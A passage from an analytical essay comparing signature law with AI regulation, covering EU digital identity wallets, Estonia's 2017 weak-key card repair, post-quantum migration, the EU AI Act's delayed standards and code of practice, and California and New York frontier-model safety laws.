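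The Commission adopted the first rules for wallets on 28 November 2024, according to the consultancy GDPRLocal's guide *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. The lists for qualified certificates and remote signing devices followed in the second half of 2025, after the deadline. By April 2026 there were 31 implementing acts, which refer to dozens of technical standards, according to *Status-Check* (2026) by the signature company Namirial. One of the latest acts covers how people enrol in a wallet.

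Under the wallet rules, a country can build its own wallet, commission one or recognise a private one. But every wallet has to meet the same technical standard, according to GDPRLocal, so that one from any member state works in the others. Banks, telecoms companies and other regulated firms must accept wallets a year after the countries' deadline, whereas the law did not name companies that had to accept website certificates.

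EU countries must offer a digital wallet within two years of the first technical rules for wallets taking effect. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), gives that date as 24 December 2024, so the deadline is 24 December 2026. The Commission had proposed counting from when the law itself took effect. Counting from the technical rules was more sensible, because a country cannot build a compatible wallet before it knows what the wallet has to be compatible with.

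Even so, most countries will be late. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 member states had delivered a wallet. In late October, the tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* still showed three wallets in full use, with eight in public pilots and 22 in closed ones, across 37 jurisdictions, some of them outside the EU. On 2 December a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that Latvia expected to launch in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026)).

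Some of the delay comes from ordinary government procurement. Latvia, for example, is still working on its regulations and contracts. But the common standards are also late. According to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wrote that no wallet was certified in early 2026 and that it did not expect a security standard for wallets by the end of the year. The Latvian official said in December that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

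Until a European certification scheme is ready, countries certify wallets under national schemes. The same arrangement split the market for remote signing devices. This time the Commission has set common requirements for the national schemes, which should limit the differences between them. No one will know how well that works until wallets from many countries are in use.

Tests of whether the wallets will work together have had mixed results. In late 2025 the Commission brought together developers from 16 countries to test their products with one another's. Biometric Update reports that 74% of 570 tests between participants' products succeeded, but only 44% of 101 tests against the Commission's own sample software did. These were early versions, and the event was meant to find faults. But the lower figure matters, because two products can work together because they depart from the specification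 in the same way, and then fail with a third. After a large cross-border pilot, the Luxembourg government (2025) called interoperability "achievable but fragile" and recommended that the EU test every wallet against the common standards.

Europe has therefore had two kinds of delay. After 1999 and again after 2014, providers could start selling before the Commission had listed the standards they needed, and countries filled the gaps in different ways. With wallets, countries must wait for the standards or launch an app that may need changes later. The second delay is more visible and more embarrassing because it comes with a public deadline. It is probably easier to fix, since changing 27 apps that few people use yet is simpler than reconciling national systems that companies and public offices already depend on.

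## What happens when an approved algorithm or device fails, or a better one appears?

Every digital signature depends on an algorithm and on a device or program that runs it, and either may turn out to be weaker than the people who approved it believed. Legislators have mostly dealt with ageing algorithms by keeping them out of the statute and putting them on a list that specialists can update. These lists have worked well for retiring old algorithms, but they did not help in 2017, when researchers found that certified chips were generating weak keys. They have also delayed technology that better protects privacy in the EU's digital wallets.

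### Lists with end dates

If a statute names an algorithm, parliament has to amend it when cryptographers break that algorithm, but if it only demands security, companies have to guess which algorithms are secure enough. Germany tried to avoid both problems with the kind of multi-level legislation that Koops recommended. Its Signature Act of 2001 set the general requirements, and an ordinance under the Act required the national telecoms regulator to publish a list of suitable algorithms and key lengths every year. An algorithm counted as suitable only if specialists were almost certain that nobody could forge a signature undetected during the period in question.

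Each entry had an end date, normally at least six years away, so a company buying smart cards knew roughly how long it could use them. The regulator could revise the list sooner if somebody found a new attack.

Germany's list of approved algorithms ended the use of SHA-1, a widely used hash function, for signing documents more than eight years before anyone broke it in practice. A forger who can find two texts with the same hash can get someone to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other. In 2005 a team led by the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang showed how to find such a pair about 2,000 times faster than by brute force. The attack still took too much computing power to carry out, but the list barred signing documents with SHA-1 from mid-2008. Certificate authorities could use it a little longer, and people could check existing certificates with it until the end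 of 2015. Researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced the first actual pair in February 2017.

Retiring an algorithm also weakens every document already signed with it. The ordinance therefore required anyone who needed a signed document after the algorithm's approval expired to add a new signature and a time stamp before that date. The time stamp shows that the old signature existed while forging it was still infeasible. This was a lot of work for a company with a large archive.

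In 2017, the EU Regulation displaced Germany's signature law, and the list with it. By then a group of European certification bodies had started a shared list, the Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms, for which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is now responsible. It separates recommended algorithms from older ones that may stay in use until a deadline. For RSA keys shorter than 3,000 bits, for example, the deadline was set for the end of 2025. *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) explains that the list is compulsory for national identity data in the new digital wallets.

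### Weak keys from certified chips

SHA-1 weakened slowly and in public, so a list of approved algorithms updated yearly could keep up. In 2017 researchers found that a chip was generating weak RSA keys. RSA itself was sound, so no list of algorithms could have revealed the flaw.

An RSA key is safe only if nobody can work out the two primes behind it, as anyone can with Ann's 3233. Software usually finds such primes by trying large random numbers until one is prime. This is slow on a smart card, so the German chipmaker Infineon supplied a software library that built primes from a formula. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues worked out the formula just by studying keys that the chips had produced. Each prime was a multiple of one large fixed number, plus the remainder from dividing some power of 65537 by that number.

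Suppose the fixed number is 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. Dividing a large random prime by 210 can leave 48 different remainders, but the formula allows only 12 of them. For a 2048-bit key, the chips used the product of the first 126 primes, which is nearly as long as the prime itself. An attacker who guessed the right remainder would then have little of the prime left to find.

A method Don Coppersmith published in the 1990s can recover a whole prime from about half of the information in it. The remainder had about 2^254 possible values, too many to guess. Since half of the information was enough, the researchers could replace the fixed number with a smaller one that divides it. That cut the number of guesses to about 2^34, or 17 billion, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* by Cybernetica, a company that worked on Estonia's repair.

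Breaking a 2048-bit key took at most 141 years of work by one processor core. An attacker could rent that much computing time, spread over many machines, for about $40,000, and would need only half of it on average. This was too expensive for forging the signatures of a whole country, but a criminal might have paid it for the key of one company director. The attacker needed only the public key, and Estonia let anyone look up public keys.

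Longer keys were not always safer, because the library changed its fixed number only at certain key lengths. A 1280-bit key was harder to break than a 2048-bit one, but a list that approves RSA keys by minimum length would have ranked the 2048-bit key as safer.

The formula also left a pattern in the public key that software could detect in microseconds. Nemec and colleagues used it to test the keys of a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens and found that 71,417 (55%) were weak. All 4,414 keys from e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, were weak, but none of the 30,471 keys for signing by mobile phone were.

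### Why certification missed the flaw

Devices with the flawed library had passed evaluation under two respected schemes, the American FIPS 140-2 and the international Common Criteria. Some had reached the fifth of the seven Common Criteria assurance levels. Infineon supplied the library as compiled code, without the source code, even for certification.

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, note that Common Criteria mainly evaluates how a manufacturer develops a product, on the assumption that a good process will probably produce a secure product. In this respect it resembles a management rule. They compared more than 5,000 certificates with public records of security flaws. Products with stricter evaluations had barely fewer known flaws (correlations of 0.07 or weaker), though the flaws tended to be less severe. So certification seems to do some good, but a high certification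 level is poor evidence that a product has no serious flaw.

Certification may also have helped the flaw spread. A card maker builds on a chip that already has a certificate, and refers to that certificate when it applies for its own. Janovsky and colleagues found 119 certificates that referred to certificates for products with the flawed library. In *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), Estonia's information system authority (RIA) put the number of affected chips worldwide at a billion or more. They were in identity documents from Slovakia, Spain, Taiwan and other countries, as well as in laptops and access cards.

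The same complicated chain of suppliers made it hard to warn people. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017. On 20 June an Austrian provider reported the problem under the EU Regulation's incident rules, and a memo went to every member state. It named two card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same library, so the Estonian government did not realise the memo concerned it. When Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the connection through the certificates, automatic searching alone did not lead from the memo to the Estonian card, and they needed an expert to spot the shared library.

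### How Estonia repaired its cards

The researchers told the Estonian authority about the flaw directly on 30 August 2017, about two months before the full paper came out. The flaw affected around 800,000 cards, belonging to more than half of the country's population, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). In *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*, a thesis based on interviews with 41 of the experts involved, Valtna-Dvořák (2020) describes a race to remove the risk before the paper was published.

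Cybernetica estimated that replacing the cards would take at least a year. Nobody could fix the library on cards already in use, because such code is usually stored in read-only memory. The simplest repair, which the researchers suggested for users of other devices, was to generate a good RSA key on a computer and copy it to the chip. Estonia couldn't do that, because a rule protecting the keys made a card's signatures legally binding only if the card generated its own key and never released it.

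The chip could also make signatures with elliptic curves, which use different mathematics and much shorter keys. Estonia's mobile signing service had switched to them some years earlier, so most signing software already accepted them. The authorities could also update cards over the internet, using a system they had built to correct badly coded certificates. They released the update on 25 October, but the system struggled when hundreds of thousands of people needed it at once.

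On 3 November the police suspended, but did not revoke, the certificates of 760,000 cards, so cardholders could still renew them from home or at a police office. By 28 March 2018, people had renewed 339,000 cards remotely and 132,000 at police offices, according to RIA's *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018). RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives a final count of 494,000, or 95% of the cards that people used electronically. The state revoked almost 300,000 others on 1 April. The authority knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

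Contracts signed with the old keys kept their value because legally binding Estonian signatures had always carried a time stamp, which showed that they were made before the flaw became known. The EU Regulation allows qualified signatures without a time stamp, and these would have been open to more doubt.

The authority thought that Estonia would have suffered much more if the card had contained only one cryptographic library. People could also switch to mobile signing, and 26,000 more did so by December, whereas Korean banks had built their services around a single certificate. This is only one case, and Estonia was also lucky that honest researchers found the flaw first. Still, the second algorithm made a repair possible within two months, and no certificate or approved list had indicated that Estonia would need one.

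### What the approved list kept out of the wallet

A list of approved methods can also exclude good ones. In 2024 a group of cryptographers complained that the EU's digital wallet would not protect privacy as well as the law required, although suitable technology had existed for about 25 years.

Suppose Éva uses her wallet to prove to two websites that she is over 18. The wallet holds a credential, a statement of her identity data that the state has digitally signed. Even if she reveals only her age, both websites receive the same signature. The signature is a long number unique to her credential, so the websites can compare records and see that the same person visited both.

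The wallet's designers responded by having the state give Éva a batch of copies of the credential, each with a different signature. Her wallet uses each copy once, so websites can no longer match her visits with each other. But the state knows which signatures it gave her, so it can identify her if a website passes one on. States and wallets also have to manage a lot of extra keys.

Anonymous credentials would solve this. Éva's wallet would send a mathematical proof that it holds a valid signature from the state, without sending the signature itself. Each proof looks different, and even the state cannot connect it to her. The amended Regulation says that the wallet's technical framework must not let issuers track people, and must support techniques that ensure "unlinkability". (Until a correction in April 2025, the text said "unlikeability".)

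Bormann and Lehmann give two reasons why the wallet does not use such credentials yet. First, the proofs are not on the Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms list, which the wallet has to follow for identity data. Second, the wallet must tie each credential to a key in secure hardware so that people cannot copy and share it, but the available secure chips support only ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature that is hard to combine with these proofs. In a later talk, Lehmann and two colleagues suggested that the technical framework is far less ambitious than the law.

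In *Follow-up to Cryptographers' Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (July 2024), the cryptographers looked for a way to make anonymous credentials work on the phones people already own. By June 2026, in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis considered this hardware problem solved. The phone's chip makes an ordinary ECDSA signature, and the wallet proves that the signature is valid without revealing the chip's key. They roughly estimate that this takes less than half a second. The technical papers for a second version of the wallet consider two such designs, and the European standards body ETSI is writing a standard.

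So the approved hardware is no longer a good reason to exclude anonymous credentials, but the missing standards still are, at least for identity data. Flamini and colleagues, who design these protocols and naturally want to see them used, suggest starting with online age checks, where privacy matters more and the security requirements are lower. Moro's *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption* argues that the delay is mainly due to the technology and institutions already in place, and cannot be put down to officials who do not care about privacy. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Digital Identity Wallets* (2025) also describes the technology as promising but not yet widely adopted.

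Specialists who maintain a list have good reason to be slow, because everyone will know they made a mistake if an approved method is broken, but few people will notice the loss of privacy if a good one is left out. In this case the list overrode an aim that the legislature had written into the law, and nobody had to explain why or say when the conflict would end. Algorithms on the German list had to be removed by a set date, but there is no comparable deadline for considering new ones.

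### Moving signatures to new algorithms

The next replacement is much larger than Estonia's because it covers both RSA and elliptic curves, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. NIST, the American standards agency, published its first "post-quantum" signature standards in August 2024, based on mathematical problems that seem to be hard even for quantum computers. The main standard produces signatures of at least 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for the usual kind of ECDSA, and the larger size is awkward for smart cards. A draft NIST timetable from November 2024 would discourage the weaker key lengths after 2030 and stop approving RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. An EU roadmap of June 2025 set a similar goal of moving high-risk uses to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 and most others by 2035.

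Replacing encryption algorithms is more urgent than replacing signature algorithms, because someone can record encrypted messages today and read them once the algorithm fails. A forger has to wait until the signature algorithm fails, but can then sign a contract and backdate it. Documents that have to last for decades therefore need a new time stamp, made with a stronger algorithm, before the old algorithm fails.

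On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant algorithms. The agency's own list of approved algorithms already set a deadline of 1 January 2027. The NSA wrote in its notice, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". British officials confirmed this but saw no immediate threat. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that the real measure of readiness was how easily an organisation can change algorithms.

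Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each of the two AI companies had been testing models it had not released when its researchers discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so a software update that keeps the same algorithm will not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They are not publishing their methods.

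The statement names no algorithm, so there is no public confirmation that the weaknesses affect any signature algorithm in use. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That would include nearly all qualified electronic signatures, but his advice is a precaution and does not identify what the researchers found.

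A signature provider therefore knows even less than Estonia did from the June 2017 memo, which named two products. But the advice is easier to follow, because a provider can move to the post-quantum standards without knowing which old algorithm is weak.

New algorithms can fail too. In July 2026 Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating and no production system used. The model took about 60 hours, according to eSecurityPlanet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought AI could hardly have become good at this work at a better time, since researchers can now test the new algorithms before the world depends on them.

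HAWK is a good reason to approve algorithms slowly, and the same reasoning applies to the wallet. The anonymous credentials now on offer would keep Éva's visits private even from someone with a quantum computer, but that person could forge the proofs. Flamini and colleagues say that fully post-quantum versions need a bit more research. Approving today's designs would improve privacy soon but require another change later.

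The wallet will probably have to change anyway. If ECDSA had to be replaced, a provider that signs on its own server could switch algorithms centrally, an advantage of remote signing that the 2016 device standards did not account for. Changing the algorithm for the identity data would be harder because that data depends on secure chips in millions of phones. Estonia's cards already had a second algorithm on the chip, but the chips that Bormann and Lehmann describe support only ECDSA. They want chipmakers and standards bodies to start designing post-quantum hardware now, before the credentials that will use it are finished.

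## Where do AI rules name the method today, and where do they leave it open?

Most AI safety rules leave the method open. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for risky systems and relies on standards bodies to work out how companies can meet them, but by October 2026 only one of those standards had legal effect. California and New York require the largest developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. The clearest exception is that the EU and both states use the amount of computing that went into training a model to decide who faces the strictest duties.

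### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. It now bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and treats other uses as high-risk if they could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or supports robot-assisted surgery. Most other AI systems face few duties or none.

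This classification is largely technology-neutral because it depends on what a system does. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it uses a neural network or an older logic-based technique. During drafting, AI companies and national governments wanted a narrower definition of AI, limited to machine learning, so that firms could tell more easily whether the law covered them. The final definition is broad and could cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

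Suppose Marta runs a small company in Kraków that sells software for ranking job applicants. She has to manage the software's risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, keep logs, document how it works and let the employer's staff oversee it. The software has to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. She also needs a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product.

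The duty to be accurate is a performance rule, the duties to manage risk and quality are management rules, and none of them names an algorithm or a test. The accuracy rule is also looser than most performance rules in signature law. An engineer can check whether a signing method reveals later changes to a document, as New Zealand's statute requires. But if Marta's software wrongly rejects one good applicant in 25, the Act does not settle whether that is accurate enough, and she could be fined up to 3% of her annual turnover if she guesses wrong.

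Some companies cannot be sure whether their system is high-risk. The Act was almost two years old in June, when *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reported that the Commission had released draft guidelines on the question.

### How a standard gets legal force

Article 40 of the Act deals with this vagueness through the EU's usual presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate the legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI, and a joint committee called JTC 21 drafts them. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, Marta can follow the standard or show that another method is good enough.

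For some companies, following a listed standard has a benefit beyond the presumption of conformity. Several EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets manufacturers of products that contain high-risk AI keep this option only if they also follow listed standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, covering all the technical requirements for the AI. Otherwise they have to use an outside assessor. Because following the standards saves the cost of an audit, many manufacturers will probably treat them as compulsory, even though they are voluntary in law.

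Article 41 lets the Commission write a substitute, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following the specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. A company that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

Common specifications, the fallback, could have prevented a gap when the standards bodies missed their deadlines, but the July 2026 amendment mentions that they were late too. The Commission may have expected the standards to arrive soon enough to make a substitute pointless, since it has to repeal the overlapping parts of the specifications once it lists a standard.

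### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee started work on requirements that could still change. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the first deadline as April 2025. The standards bodies missed it, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, which they also missed.

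Euronews (2025) had reported in April that the standards bodies expected editing, assessment and voting to take up much of 2025 and part of 2026, and that they wanted the standards to reflect a consensus among European stakeholders. Reaching consensus takes time when people disagree about matters such as how to measure bias.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten that process. Normally, national members comment on a draft in a stage called the enquiry, then hold a formal vote. Under the new rule, a draft that gets a positive result in the enquiry skips the vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee will deal with any comments in the next version, which it will start preparing as soon as it publishes the first. CEN and CENELEC called the change exceptional and temporary. Skipping the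 vote saves months, but a company that builds its procedures around the first version may soon have to revise them.

The first standard written for the EU AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described it as part of a broader suite of standards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision listing it appeared in the Official Journal.

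The table matches the Act's requirements to the main standards. The standards' numbers come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. The letters "pr" mark a draft standard.

| Requirement | Standard | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Listed, gives a presumption of conformity |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
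| Quality of data | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Duties for general-purpose models | None | Not yet requested by the Commission |

Marta can now get a presumption that her company's procedures are adequate. But she has no listed standard for judging whether her data are biased or her software is accurate, which matters more to job applicants. Good procedures do not guarantee a good product. Common Criteria certification, which also focused mainly on procedures, missed the flaw in Estonia's identity cards.

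### Moving the date

Marta's duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities and the system of outside assessors. It concludes that keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly.

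The Commission had proposed tying the start of these duties to the availability of standards or other help, much as the deadline for digital wallets is counted from the wallet's technical rules. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Marta can plan around a fixed date, but the standards may not be ready by then either. The preamble says only that the Commission should have the supporting documents ready in time.

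The delay will also have effects after December 2027, because a company that puts a system on the market before then can go on selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A rival who launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore avoid duties that Marta would face if she launched in January 2028. Software changes often, so many of these exemptions may be short, but they reward companies for launching early and then leaving the design largely unchanged.

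Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought they only gave the EU more time. Raposo's broader complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If that is right, good standards will clarify the burden but not reduce it much. They would still help, because a small company can hardly estimate the cost of a duty when nobody has written down what it involves.

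Signature providers also waited years for standards after 1999, but they could at least start selling in the meantime.

The EU did not wait for standards before using the same regulation to ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. These measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

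This is a performance rule with examples. It lists measures for developers to consider but doesn't specify how many failures are too many. Parliament and the Council evidently thought the harm serious enough to accept that uncertainty, but they gave companies another 16 months for recruitment software.

### Who decides what counts as good enough?

The AI Act leaves more to standards bodies than signature law did. A standard for signature formats specifies where software should look for a certificate, which few people outside the industry care about, but a standard on bias may affect who gets a job interview. The committees that write such standards belong to private organisations, and companies can afford to send more experts to meetings than charities or unions can.

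Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that the Commission had not done enough to make standard-setting transparent, inclusive and accountable. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, and is working to involve civil society more. But she asked it to press the standards bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions.

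Her finding counters the claim that nobody in public office checks the standards. It does less to address the worry about who writes the first draft, because a reviewer mostly sees the options that the committee chose to include. Speed makes that worry harder to address. The October 2025 decision kept the enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders, but a group that objects at that stage may have to wait for the next version to see any change.

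### Where the EU names a technology

The AI Act departs furthest from neutrality in its rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for them. It classified AI by intended use, and these models have no single use. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, legislators added a chapter with two levels of duties.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to evaluate and attack their own models to find dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.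 Ten thousand chips, each completing a thousand trillion operations a second, would pass the threshold in about twelve days.

Unlike the presumption of conformity, this presumption works against the company. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the higher class, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

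France, Germany and Italy opposed the two levels during the negotiations, arguing that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology itself. Industry groups agreed. Their principle was consistent, but following it would have left the Act with rules for an exam-scoring tool and none for a model that can score exams, write software and give medical advice.

The departure from neutrality therefore probably helped the Act last. A law becomes outdated when new technology falls outside it, so whether a provision widens or narrows the law's reach matters most. The Act's broad definition of AI widened its reach by being neutral, and the chapter on general-purpose models did so by naming a kind of technology.

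Some of the Act's neutral provisions may age worse. The Commission can add new high-risk uses, but only within the areas the Act already lists, so a system that works across many areas may not fit any of them. The duty to manage risks covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks, although large models sometimes develop abilities that their makers did not predict. Neutral wording also leaves political decisions, such as how much bias to tolerate, to standards committees. When a statute names a technology, elected politicians have to revisit the decision as the technology changes, though India's experience shows how slow this can be.

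The threshold has weaknesses too. It measures the computation used in training, so a developer who finds a way to train with less can stay below it with a model that is just as dangerous. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the number by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Koops recommended this kind of multi-level legislation.

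A training-compute threshold gives developers legal certainty because they can calculate the operations before training starts, whereas they may not know how dangerous a model is until long afterwards. But the threshold only determines who has the extra duties, not how to test for danger or how safe the model has to be.

The 2026 amendment names technologies for a different purpose, the approval of outside assessors. Assessors have to apply by type of AI, and a new annex lists the types, including systems based on logic or expert knowledge, machine learning that processes text or images, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. An assessor who is good at checking medical images may know little about language models, so a technology-neutral category would be a poor guide to competence. The Commission can also update this list by delegated act.

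### A code without a presumption

For general-purpose models, a code of practice currently stands in for harmonised standards. Article 56 of the Act provides for such codes. Almost a thousand stakeholders helped draft the first, which appeared in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

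The safety chapter consists mostly of management rules. A developer writes a framework that defines risk levels and the steps it will take when a model approaches them. The developer then tests each model against the framework and sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code describes a good evaluation in more detail than the Act does, but it leaves much of the choice of tests and acceptable risk levels to the developer.

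The code's legal status is weaker than a standard's. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only standards can give a presumption of conformity. The preamble to the July 2026 amendment says that codes have "limited legal effect". The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers may rely on a code it finds adequate.

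A developer who signs therefore has a good idea of what the Commission will accept, which matters because the Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026. Signing gives less protection if a court later reads the Act differently. A developer who refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance in some other way, with no listed standard to use. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write one.

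This may be reasonable for now, because researchers still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a standard that fixed today's tests might soon be out of date. But it leaves the code as the only route that a regulator has publicly called adequate, which may make other routes look suspect. UNCITRAL warned of the same effect with electronic signatures.

### California and New York: write your own plan

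American state laws leave still more to the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also cover how the company reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or name a test. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within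 30 days.

A company must also publish a report when it releases a new model. It must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A company that breaks these rules or its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also had a performance rule, which forbade developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and the legislature agreed to replace that bill with text closer to California's law, which has no such ban. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a stricter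 bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

Under these laws, developers can know many of their obligations in advance. They can work out from two figures whether California's main duties apply, and they know which documents to publish and when to report an incident. They also know what their framework requires because they wrote it, and they don't have to wait for a standards committee.

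The same feature is the laws' main weakness. Each promise a company adds is another it can break, so a cautious lawyer will advise vague wording. Certificate authorities had a similar incentive when they wrote their own practice statements. Publication partly offsets this, because journalists, customers and researchers can compare companies' frameworks and notice when a company drops a commitment. But a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it may meet its duties and still release a dangerous model.

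The number is also harder to change in California than in the EU. State officials will review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

### Can Washington override the states?

Congress used ESIGN to limit state laws on signatures, but it has not done the same for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal statute to override many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so a developer has to follow SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

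A second order, in June 2026, dealt with the models themselves. It called for a voluntary framework in which developers would let the federal government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not require licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued in October 2026 that this amounts to licensing in practice.

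Utah wrote the conditions for its certificate authority licences into the statute, but a developer who takes part in the federal framework does not know what test its model has to pass. According to the technology news site The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

The federal arrangement is technology-neutral in the sense that it names no method. But it also names no result and requires no published plan, so developers can know less in advance than under the European or state rules. Officials may have good reasons for secrecy, since a public list of dangerous abilities could help an attacker. They could still publish the procedure, the time limits and a way to appeal without revealing what they test for.

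## Which AI rules most resemble signature rules?

The AI rules that most resemble signature rules are those that require companies to mark AI-generated content. Marta can improve her recruitment software without anyone else's help, but a mark on an AI-generated image is useful only if other companies' software can find and read it. Signatures had the same problem when a Hungarian company needed a Portuguese office to check its certificate. The EU, China and California now all require marks but differ in how much of the format they fix in law.

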